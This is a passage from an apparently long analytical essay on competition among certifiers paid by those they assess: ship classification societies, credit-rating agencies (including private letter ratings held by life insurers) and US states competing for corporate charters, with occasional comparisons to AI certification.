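Suppose a society orders £600,000 of steel repairs on an old tanker that pays it £40,000 a year in fees. The owner can ask a rival society whether the work is necessary. The rival gains £40,000 a year by saying no, and much more if the owner brings twenty other ships too. People in shipping call this class hopping. *The changing role of classification societies in international shipping practice* (2008) describes the result as "unhealthy competition", in which a society has to heed the owner because the owner pays.

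De Bruyne is less sure that payment by owners leads to bad certificates. Bureau Veritas had 400,000 clients and revenue of €4.55 billion in 2016, so no single shipowner could easily pressure it. This argument is more convincing for head office than for a local branch that gets most of its work from one fleet.

The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members have agreed on how a ship may move between them. The new society must ask the old one for the ship's survey status. Under IACS's *PR1A* (2021), the day the old society receives this request determines which surveys and repairs count as overdue. According to the Polish society PRS, the new society can accept the ship only after the owner has completed the overdue work or dealt with it as the old society specified. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* adds that for ships aged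 fifteen years or more, the old society itself must be satisfied that the work is complete. Repairs that are not yet due carry over to the new society.

The tanker's owner therefore can't escape an overdue repair by moving to another member. An owner might still try to leave before the old society notices a problem, so the new society must survey each ship when it transfers, and older ships more thoroughly. For ships between five and ten years old, the surveyor examines a sample of the ballast spaces. From ten years, the surveyor also examines some cargo spaces. Tankers and bulk carriers need a full periodic survey, including docking, from fifteen years, and all other ships need one from twenty.

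A transfer can also expose the old society's mistakes. ITIC's *The Wire* (2024) describes a ship whose new society found that some of its glass did not have the required safety rating. The former society agreed that its surveyor should have noticed, and helped pay to replace the glass. If changing society were too difficult, fewer ships would be checked by a second society.

IACS also has common requirements, including structural rules for tankers and bulk carriers. A member can no longer win over the owners of these ships by allowing thinner steel, as the British Corporation might have done. A quality scheme audits the members and, according to IACS's *Classification Societies Key Role* (2022), has its own office in Southampton. Common rules can set a limit on corrosion, but a surveyor still has to inspect the tank to see whether the ship exceeds it.

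IACS members still compete for transfers. The Croatian society, CRS, advertises a move to its class as "simple and inexpensive", and ABS tells owners in its *Transfer of Class FAQs* that it is "mindful of the commercial pressures" on them. This competition does no harm if it is over price and speed. The larger gap is that owners can leave IACS. More than fifty organisations offer classification and only twelve are members, although an owner who leaves may have trouble finding insurance or a respectable flag for the ship.

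### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

RINA, the Italian society, renewed the *Erika*'s class certificate in November 1999, the month before the tanker sank and polluted the French coast. It had also issued a safety certificate on behalf of Malta, the flag state. French criminal courts convicted RINA for its part in the pollution, but disagreed about whether it could have claimed Malta's sovereign immunity. According to De Bruyne, the trial court refused immunity because RINA had inspected the ship in the owner's interest. The appeal court thought immunity could cover the certificates, perhaps even the private class certificate, but held that RINA had given it up by taking part in the case. In 2012 France's highest court largely upheld that judgment.

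ABS classed the *Prestige*, and its surveyors had last passed the ship in May 2002. That November it began to leak oil about 50 kilometres off Spain. Spain and Portugal refused it shelter, and it broke up after being towed out into the Atlantic, spilling 64,000 tons. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost. In 2012 a federal appeals court found that Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless, and did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty. Even if ABS had been careless, the decision to send a leaking tanker out to sea would have made it hard to say how much of the damage was ABS's fault.

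Other courts have been reluctant to hold societies liable. In *Marc Rich*, Britain's House of Lords ruled that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of lost cargo. It reasoned that societies were non-profit bodies working for the common good, and that liability would only add another layer of insurance. The Dutch supreme court rejected a claim over a vessel that capsized because of a corroded bottom, a year after a society had certified it. The court held that the safety rules did not exist to protect the claimant's financial interests. De Bruyne thinks that injured people, or the families of those who die, would have a better chance in England.

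The EU has regulated classification societies since 1994, and it tightened the rules after the *Erika* and again in 2009. The directive passed that year requires a member state that delegates work to a society to have a written agreement with it. If a court holds the state liable for an accident that the society caused, the state can recover the compensation from the society, without limit in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. De Bruyne points out that the directive does not define gross negligence and gives victims no claim of their own against the society. The accompanying regulation probably matters more to societies, because it lets the European Commission inspect and fine them, and withdraw the recognition they need to work for EU flag states.

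### A ferry in the Red Sea

The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in February 2006, killing 1,097 people. It flew Panama's flag, and the classification society RINA had classed it and certified it on Panama's behalf. Victims' families sued RINA in Genoa, where it is based. RINA argued that it shared Panama's immunity because it had been doing Panama's work, and in 2012 the Genoa court accepted this argument in one of the cases.

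In another case the Genoa court asked the EU's highest court for guidance. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020) went against RINA. It held that a private company can claim immunity only if it has used public powers, and that working for a state is not enough. RINA had checked whether the ship met requirements that Panama chose and interpreted. If a ship cannot sail after losing its certificate, that is because the law forbids it, not because the society is punishing the owner. The Court left the final decision to the Italian courts, and Italy's supreme court then let the claims go ahead, according to Lloyd's List's *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules*.

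Eighteen years after the sinking, three experts appointed by the Genoa court reported that RINA had been negligent in its checks and should not have issued the certificates. Preve (2026) writes in *Negligence by Rina* that RINA now risks paying very large sums. But at the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, £1 million payable after eighteen years is worth only about £180,000 at the start, and the surveyors who passed the ferry may well have retired by then.

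### Why standards improved

Liability probably did the least to improve classification. Claims took too long, and until 2020 a society could hope that its public role would protect it from them. Concern for its reputation helped Lloyd's Register recover after 1834, but reputational damage is a weaker threat to a large modern society. RINA certified both the *Erika* and the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, which sank, and it is still a multinational whose projects include Genoa's new bridge and breakwater.

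The agreement among rivals has a clearer effect, because it removes the main reward for class hopping. It would achieve little if owners could use societies outside the association, so it depends on insurers and governments rejecting certificates from weak societies. Public recognition gives societies access to a large market that they could lose, but it also brings them customers who must buy a certificate whether or not they care about its quality. Nobody seems to have measured these effects separately, and port inspections were also improving ships over the same period.

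An association of established societies can also keep out competitors. If insurers and governments prefer its members, a newcomer that cannot join will struggle to find clients, however good its surveyors are. The members also write the common rules, and they might have been slow to accept the lighter steel designs that the British Corporation offered. The European Commission investigated these concerns under competition law, and in 2009 it made IACS promise to admit members on objective criteria and to let outsiders take part in its technical work. The Croatian and Polish societies joined in June 2011, according to IACS (2011). The Croatian society can offer owners a cheap transfer, but if the ship comes from another member, the Croatian society has to ask that member which repairs are overdue.

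## Credit-rating agencies: payment by the party being judged

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most ratings, and the borrower usually pays them, as a shipowner pays a classification society. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Pluses and minuses split most of these grades into finer steps called notches. A rating of BBB− or better is "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk". Competition is easier to study among rating agencies than among ship surveyors, because researchers can compare thousands of ratings with bond prices and later defaults.

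### How borrowers came to pay

The agencies first sold manuals of ratings to investors. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. One explanation, repeated in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that cheap photocopying spread at about the same time, so investors could copy someone else's manual. Issuers also became more willing to pay after the railway company Penn Central defaulted on its short-term debt in 1970, because sound companies then had to convince nervous lenders that they were safer.

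Under the issuer-pays model, the agency charges the company it rates and publishes the rating for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, so a $500 million bond could bring in $212,500. Investors considering the bond want an accurate rating, but the company wants a high one because it lowers its borrowing costs.

The agencies replied that no fee was worth a damaged reputation. Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, said in 1995 that the firm's track record was its "bread and butter". But in 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", a remark quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. He explained that issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

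### Ratings as permits

Regulators also began to use ratings in their rules. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds listed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975 the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), began to base brokers' capital requirements on ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, and other regulators adopted the same category. Some investors can now hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings.

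A rating can therefore be worth buying even if nobody believes it. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* gives an example from American insurance. An insurer with a $100 million bond rated BBB must set aside about $1.5 million of capital, less than half what it would need if the rating were BB+, two notches lower. The higher rating frees more than $1.5 million for the insurer to pay out or invest, however risky the bond is. The Californian proposal to give certified AI developers a defence against lawsuits could have created similar demand, since a certificate would have provided that defence whether or not the assessor had been careful.

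Official status also discouraged new agencies. An SEC commissioner, Paul Atkins, complained in 2008 that the Commission had helped create an oligopoly in which three recognised firms had more than 90 per cent of the market. Many politicians and regulators concluded that more competition would improve ratings.

### Shopping, catering and milking

*Ratings shopping* means collecting several ratings and publishing only the highest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models it with agencies that are honest but make mistakes, and investors who take the published rating at face value. If an agency's error is typically about one notch in either direction (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one notch), the higher of two independent ratings will be 0.56 notches too high on average, and the highest of three will be 0.85 notches too high. Adding an agency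 therefore makes published ratings less accurate, even if no agency lowers its standards.

The bias shrinks when the agencies agree, as they tend to on a simple bond, so an issuer gains little there by shopping for ratings. It gains more on structured products, which are bundles of mortgages or other loans that a bank divides into slices, with the lower slices absorbing losses first. Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many ratings the issuer had asked for. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* examines the case where they can't tell whether the issuer approached an agency.

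*Catering* means loosening a rating to win business that might otherwise go to a rival. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models an agency that shows the issuer a proposed rating before being paid. The issuer buys a good rating and walks away from a bad one. Some investors take ratings at face value, which makes a good rating more valuable to sell. The agency weighs the fee against the future business it would lose if a default exposed an inflated rating.

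A hypothetical example shows how a rival can make inflating ratings profitable. An agency's fee is £200,000, its future business is worth £5 million, and there is a 6 per cent chance that the product defaults and ruins its reputation. Inflating the rating would cost the agency £300,000 on average, more than the fee, so it stays honest. If a rival takes half of the future business, the expected cost falls to £150,000 and inflating the rating becomes profitable. A boom that halves the chance of default has the same effect. Bolton and colleagues also find that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even when both rate exactly as the single agency would, because the issuer can shop between them.

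*Reputation milking* means using trust earned earlier to profit from lower standards. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, assume that investors can't be sure whether an agency is principled or calculating. A calculating agency rates carefully at first so that investors think it is principled. As trust grows, investors buy more of what it approves and its fees rise. If complex products provide most of its income, the agency eventually earns more by approving bad products than by protecting its reputation. Defaults then destroy investors' confidence, and the agency has to earn it again. Income from simpler ratings can keep the agency honest, because it would risk losing that income too.

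The years before the financial crisis resemble this model. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn attribute most of the growth in the industry's profits to structured products. The resemblance does not prove that Moody's deliberately sacrificed its reputation. Its analysts may have believed their ratings, since house prices had been rising for years and few of the products had yet failed.

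In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tried to separate shopping from catering by studying collateralised debt obligations, which repackage other debts into slices. Slices that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA defaulted more often than slices with an AAA rating from only one agency. Shopping predicts the opposite, because a slice with only one AAA rating may have been refused one by the other agency. When one agency's model permitted a larger AAA slice, the other agency tended to stretch its own result to match. This looks like catering, and forcing issuers to publish every rating would not have prevented it, because both ratings were already public.

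### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch was founded in 1913 but was a minor firm until new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and it began to merge with other firms. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could measure the effect of competition. They compared Moody's and S&P ratings from 1995 to 2006 in industries where Fitch's share was large with those in industries where it was small.

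About one firm in five had a rating one notch higher where Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher. Comparing each firm only with itself over time, and allowing for changes in its accounts, reduced this figure to about one in nine. For individual bonds, the figure was about one in seventeen.

Ratings became less informative, which was more serious than the rise in the average rating. In one calculation, junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

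Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even when the company refuses to pay. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but not hide the other two. Becker and Milbourn think competition from Fitch reduced its rivals' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. Price competition has much the same effect in Strausz's model of certifiers.

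But Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and something else might have raised both its share and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries where borrowing or profits were growing. They also predicted its later share in each industry from its 1995 share, so events after 1995 could not distort the comparison. This works only if the industries where Fitch began small had no other reason for their ratings to rise. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) allowed for unobserved influences on each industry and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The result for corporate bonds is therefore less secure than its frequent citation suggests.

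Other markets give it some support. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* looked at ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, though pressure from regulators reduced the temptation to inflate ratings.

*Competition and Credit Ratings after the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) studies ratings of bonds backed by commercial mortgages after the financial crisis, when newer agencies entered the market. Conditions favoured strict newcomers, because the older agencies had lost credibility and investors were more wary. But the entrants rated more generously than the incumbents, especially on slices that receive only interest payments, and the incumbents became more generous as the entrants gained market share. Investors'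 wariness was apparently not enough to keep ratings strict while issuers still chose the agency.

### When investors pay

S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974 is close to a natural experiment. Moody's had already been charging issuers for over three years, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the expected fee was large or because the issuer's credit was weak.

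Moody's is a good comparison because a change in the economy should have affected both agencies. The study shows that S&P became more generous, but not necessarily less accurate, since its earlier ratings might have been too harsh. If S&P was only correcting that harshness, though, it is hard to see why the correction should have depended on the fee.

Egan-Jones, a small American agency that charged investors, had the opposite effect to Fitch. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings followed the company's credit risk more closely, and changes in them were more informative to investors. Egan-Jones could not win issuers from S&P by offering better grades, but it could embarrass S&P by spotting trouble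 first. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so whatever drew its attention to them may explain some of the improvement.

The photocopying problem remains. An agency that sells to investors must keep its ratings from everybody else, and then the public cannot use them.

### A stricter entrant

Competition worked better in the market for ratings of insurance companies, which tell customers whether an insurer is likely to be able to pay claims. A.M. Best had a near-monopoly on these ratings until S&P entered the market. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that an insurer needed to be financially stronger to get a given rating from S&P than to get the equivalent from A.M. Best. The insurers that bought a second rating from S&P tended to be the stronger ones within their A.M. Best grade.

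They attribute this to A.M. Best putting insurers of quite different quality into the same grade. The strongest insurers in a grade gained nothing from being there, so they would pay for a tougher test that set them apart. This resembles Lizzeri's theory, in which sellers of good products move to the certifier that reveals more.

The market for insurer ratings differed from the one for corporate bond ratings in several ways. S&P was entering a monopoly, where a second opinion could add new information, whereas Moody's and S&P already rated almost all corporate bonds. An insurer's customers, or the brokers who advised them, had reason to care whether it could pay claims, and a rating that only met a regulatory minimum would not satisfy them. S&P also had a valuable reputation in other markets, which lax early ratings of insurers might have damaged.

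Analysts who recommend shares are another exception. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition improved the analysts' work. The investors who use the recommendations pay for them indirectly, and the analysts make short-term predictions, whereas a rating agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures.

### Reforms after 2008

New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, was the first to act. In June 2008 he reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch that they would charge for reviewing mortgage deals even if the issuer did not end up hiring them, and would disclose which deals they had reviewed. Bolton and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, in which the issuer pays before it learns the rating and the agency must publish the result. The agreement was temporary and covered only mortgage products.

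The SEC tried to encourage unsolicited ratings. From 2010, it required issuers of structured products to make the data they gave the agency they hired available to other recognised agencies. Few of the other agencies used it, presumably because rating a complicated deal takes weeks and they would not be paid for the work.

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required agencies to disclose more about their methods and their past accuracy. It also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so that a high rating would no longer serve as a regulatory permit. This was difficult because regulators still needed some measure of risk, and the obvious alternative was to let financial firms judge the risk of their own investments.

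An attempt to make rating agencies legally liable failed almost at once. Dodd–Frank repealed an exemption so that investors could sue an agency as an expert if an issuer quoted its rating in an official offering document. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required offering documents for bonds backed by loans to include ratings, so new issues of these bonds stopped. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and they later extended this permission indefinitely.

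*Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate ratings before and after the Act. Afterwards, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. These effects were stronger where Fitch was a weaker competitor and the two larger agencies had more reputation to protect. An agency that fears lawsuits can protect itself by lowering ratings across the board, which makes it stricter but not more accurate.

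The European Commission proposed in 2011 that issuers should generally have to change agency after three years. The EU's 2013 regulation required rotation only for re-securitisations, which are structured products made from other structured products, and only after four years. A fixed term removes one reason to please a client, because leniency cannot prolong the relationship, but a rule this narrow could not have much effect on the whole market. The regulation also lets investors claim damages from an agency if they can show that it broke one of a list of rules, intentionally or through gross negligence, and that this affected the rating.

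The most radical proposal was to stop issuers from choosing who rated them. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, under which a board would have assigned an agency to give each structured product its first rating, so that agencies could not win the work by promising a good grade. House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with an instruction to the SEC to study the problem and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC reported in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but it never created the system, so nobody knows whether compulsory assignment would have improved ratings.

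### Private ratings for life insurers

Dodd–Frank's instruction to remove ratings applied to federal regulators, but American states regulate insurance. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has its own office of credit analysts. Under a rule that the NAIC adopted in 2004, insurers need not submit a bond to that office if a recognised agency has rated it. The rating converts directly into the grade that determines how much capital an insurer must hold. An insurers' trade association had praised the plan as "regulatory streamlining", according to Insurance Journal (2003).

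Many insurers have since moved into private credit, which is lending outside banks and the public bond market. Much of this debt has only a *private letter rating*, which the agency shows to whoever pays for it and perhaps a few others. Regulators treat these ratings like public ones. Life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated assets in 2018 and $481 billion at the end of 2025, about 12 per cent of their rated credit, according to a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. The share was 36 per cent at Everlake, which Blackstone owns, and 24 per cent at Apollo's Athene, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*.

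Insurers say they use private ratings to keep information confidential. Drexler and Polacek (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tested this explanation in *Market Knows Best*. Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six broad grades, so insurers had to hold no more capital against an A− bond than against an AAA one, and some bought the riskiest bonds in each grade. A reform proposed in 2017 introduced twenty finer grades, which made this strategy more expensive. If insurers wanted only confidentiality, those hurt by the reform should have increased their use of private ratings about as much as the rest, but they increased it more. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found the same shift, especially among insurers short of capital.

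Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at a rate of 0.43 per cent a year, compared with 0.09 per cent for those with public ratings. After allowing for other differences between the bonds, they estimated that private ratings were inflated by about one notch overall and by three notches among the more highly rated half. Buyers also demanded an extra 1.26 percentage points of interest on privately rated bonds. Part of this extra interest compensated them for holding bonds that were harder to sell, so not all of it is evidence of inflated ratings.

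Earlier research had found investor-paid ratings more conservative than issuer-paid ones. In Drexler and Polacek's account, the investor also pays for private ratings, but these are still too high. The insurer buying the bond needs the rating to satisfy its regulator, rather than to learn about the bond. If its investments fail, policyholders and the rest of the industry may share the loss. Once Drexler and Polacek took the interest rate into account, a private rating predicted almost no additional defaults, which suggests that buyers had already noticed the risk and priced it. Making the inflation more visible to them would therefore not help much.

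Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS now supply most of these private ratings. Egan-Jones is the firm whose investor-paid ratings seem to have improved S&P's.

### The argument over the evidence

The dispute began with a small study by the NAIC's analysts of 109 securities that they had graded and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The sample probably exaggerated the problem, because an insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when it thinks the official grade is too low. The NAIC withdrew the report for more editorial work after the industry objected, and had not published a new version by June 2026.

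Fitch had meanwhile used the figures in its own report. In May 2025 KBRA accused Fitch of relying on a withdrawn study to win private credit business. Fitch replied that it had used the NAIC's published data and would update its analysis if the NAIC provided more. Both firms sell ratings, so neither was a neutral critic. That October the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that ratings on insurers' private loans might be systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*).

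The Columbia study followed in June 2026 and found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, a gap of two to three notches. Morningstar called the conclusions "severely flawed" and objected that the study grouped all the agencies together. That objection is fair because the data don't show who rated the assets that failed, so a strict agency could be blamed for losses on assets that a lax one rated. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), replying for KBRA, questioned the methods but accepted that private ratings deserve scrutiny.

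Defaults are also still rare. Drexler and Polacek counted 64 among privately rated bonds, so a few more or fewer could change their estimates noticeably. The Columbia researchers calculated that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold only about $4.5 billion more capital. ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, which defines private credit more narrowly, puts it at roughly 6 per cent of life insurers' main assets and considers that share modest. These findings give reason to doubt that inflated ratings threaten most insurers today, but less reason to trust the ratings, because the studies cover fairly good years and three separate groups using data on insurers' holdings have found that ratings were inflated.

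### Giving the regulator a veto

The NAIC has gradually required insurers to disclose more about private ratings. Since 2022 they have had to give its analysts the rating agency's written reasons for each one. An insurer that can't produce them now has to treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, which means holding $23.8 million of capital against a $100 million bond.

In August 2024 the NAIC also agreed to let its analysts challenge a rating that seems too optimistic. According to the NAIC, if a staff member or a state regulator thinks a rating is unreasonable, a committee of analysts first decides whether it agrees. The analysts may compare the bond's interest rate with those of similarly rated bonds. This test is sensible because Drexler and Polacek found that interest rates predicted defaults better than private ratings did. The analysts were due to get this power in January 2026, but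 KBRA's *Private Credit* reported a delay.

Challenging individual ratings does not address the agencies that issue them. Advisers from PwC told an NAIC working group that there was no formal process for checking whether different agencies' ratings are equivalent (NAIC, 2026). The NAIC has proposed such a process, and may bar agencies with persistent problems from supplying ratings for regulatory use. In August 2026, the working group heard comments on the proposal and sent it back for revision (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026).

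Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, warned that states competing for insurers may be tempted to loosen their rules. He criticised Delaware's regulators for missing mislabelled loans at insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the head of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners. The insurers had disclosed that more than $20 billion of their loans should have been labelled as loans to affiliated companies, and federal prosecutors were investigating them in September 2026. Rowan was not a disinterested critic, because Apollo's own insurer relies heavily on private ratings. The NAIC told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its reforms showed the state system adapting as it should. Delaware's regulators may have missed the mislabelled loans through lack of staff or attention, so their failure does not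 show that the state relaxed its rules to win business.

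## Corporate charters: states competing to supply company law

An American company can choose which state's company law governs it. A firm with its head office in Ohio and factories in Texas may incorporate in Delaware, and Delaware law then determines, for example, whether shareholders can sue a director over a careless decision. The company pays Delaware an annual franchise tax. States have competed for this revenue for more than a century, and scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether the competition helps or harms investors. Company law is public and shares have a daily price, so researchers can study this competition in ways that are impossible with AI certificates.

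### How Delaware won the business

*Corporate Chartering and Federalism* describes two alternatives to letting companies choose where to incorporate. A country can require them to incorporate where they have their main place of business, or its federal government can issue the charters itself.

New Jersey was the first state to profit from companies' freedom to choose where to incorporate. Around 1890 it began to let companies own shares in other companies, which most states restricted, and large businesses such as Standard Oil incorporated there. Delaware modelled its law on New Jersey's in 1899. In 1913, at the urging of its governor, Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey passed seven antitrust laws that removed much of what had attracted these businesses. Companies turned to Delaware and paid their fees there instead. New Jersey repealed most of the new laws within a few years, but it never recovered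 its lead.

*Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2003) covers 6,530 non-financial companies that were listed at the end of 1999. Of these, 58 per cent were incorporated in Delaware, as were 68 per cent of those that had gone public in the previous five years. Fees from companies provided an average of 17 per cent of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014), a survey of the research by a defender of state competition. Some larger states collected more, but the fees were a much smaller part of their budgets.

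Romano argues that companies trust Delaware to update its law quickly as business changes because the state gets so much of its revenue from incorporations. Delaware also has the Court of Chancery, whose judges specialise in company disputes and have built up a large body of precedent. In California, many of the trial judges who might hear such a case know little company law. California lawyers surveyed in the early 1980s said they recommended Delaware because they could advise clients more confidently on whether a transaction was legal there. Another state could copy Delaware's statutes in a single legislative session but would need decades to accumulate as many decisions.

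### Do managers choose good law?

William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, began the modern dispute in 1974. He argued that managers decide where a company incorporates and prefer law that gives them freedom and protects them from shareholders. States want the fees, so they write the law managers prefer. Cary called the result a "race for the bottom".

Ralph Winter replied in 1977. He accepted that managers choose where to incorporate and that states want fees, but argued that managers would have to choose law that was good for shareholders to keep their jobs. If a state's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for the shares of companies incorporated there. Those companies would pay more to raise money and would fall behind competitors under better law. Their low share prices would also attract buyers, who would replace the managers.

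In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) argue that competition between states works on many subjects but fails where managers have a lot to gain at shareholders' expense. Their main example is the law on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes.

Suppose a chief executive owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1 billion, and a law that obstructs takeovers would reduce the company's value by 2 per cent, or $20 million. Her shares would lose $200,000. If the law also makes her ten percentage points more likely to keep a job worth $5 million to her, she gains $500,000 and will want the company to incorporate under it. Investors may price the law correctly and still be unable to stop her, because the law obstructs the buyers who would normally take advantage of the low share price.

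Bebchuk has also argued that competition fails where company law affects outsiders, such as a company's creditors. Romano considers such effects insignificant, because company law mainly governs relations between managers and shareholders. If she is right, competition over charters differs in this respect from competition over AI assurance, where a certified hiring tool can harm outsiders such as job applicants.

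### What share prices show

Romano counts eight studies of how a company's share price changes when it announces that it will reincorporate in another state, after allowing for movements in the wider market. All eight found gains, five of which were statistically significant, and the average gain was 1.28 per cent. Romano points out that investors usually react less than this to an acquisition or a new product.

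Bebchuk and colleagues regard these gains as modest and doubt that Delaware law caused them. A company may announce other plans when it moves, and its managers may hold the vote when business is going well. Romano had compared companies that moved for different reasons, such as to prepare for acquisitions, and found no significant difference in their gains. This makes the plans a less likely explanation for the gains, but it doesn't rule out good timing.

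*Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines, 2001) compared companies by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Between 1981 and 1996, the ratio was about 5 per cent higher for Delaware companies than for similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which might explain part of the difference, since a buyer usually pays more than the market price.

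The premium varied implausibly from year to year. It was 12 per cent in 1986 and 5 per cent in 1987, then 4 per cent in 1991 and 12 per cent in 1992. Bebchuk and colleagues could think of no change in Delaware law that would explain such jumps. They also asked why, if a Delaware charter added 5 per cent to a company's value, so many companies did not have one. A $1 billion company could have gained $50 million by holding a vote and filing some papers. The companies that stayed away must have differed from the others, and that difference may also have affected their value. In Bebchuk and Cohen's data, characteristics such as size and age explained only 13 per cent of the variation in whether companies chose Delaware, which left plenty of room for unmeasured differences.

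Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined Daines's method and found a premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Other states may have caught up by copying Delaware's law, or the law may never have contributed much to the premium.

Later work has not settled the matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) reports that a study of 16 years of data, including data on foreign companies, again found that Delaware companies were worth more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) criticizes most of this research for recording a company's state of incorporation without examining that state's law.

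Even a reliable premium would not prove that competition benefits investors. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that every state might protect managers too much, yet Delaware could still be the best of them because of its courts. Proving a benefit would require comparing the states' laws with the laws they would have without competition, which nobody can observe. Similarly, if researchers found that one country's AI certificates were more reliable than another's, the better country might still be laxer than it would have been without rivals.

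### Laws against takeovers

More than forty states have laws that obstruct hostile takeovers. The most comprehensive study of how these laws affect share prices, Karpoff and Malatesta (1989), covered forty laws in twenty-six states and found that prices fell by an average of 0.4 per cent. The loss to shareholders was small, but it came from laws that states adopted one after another.

Bebchuk and Cohen examined whether antitakeover laws helped a state keep its companies. States varied greatly. Illinois had kept only 11 per cent of the companies with headquarters there, while Minnesota had kept 75 per cent. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that a state with all the standard antitakeover laws kept 49 per cent of its local companies and would have kept 23 per cent without them. They found no sign that Pennsylvania, Ohio and Massachusetts had lost companies by passing more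 extreme laws that even many supporters of competition between states condemned.

Romano objects that companies do not choose a state for its takeover laws alone. She cites studies by Daines and by Marcel Kahan in which the apparent effect of takeover laws vanished after they accounted for other features, such as the flexibility of a state's law and the quality of its courts. Kahan found this even with Bebchuk and Cohen's own data. California has no takeover law and keeps few of its companies, which seems to support Bebchuk and Cohen, but its companies were already leaving for Delaware before such laws became common.

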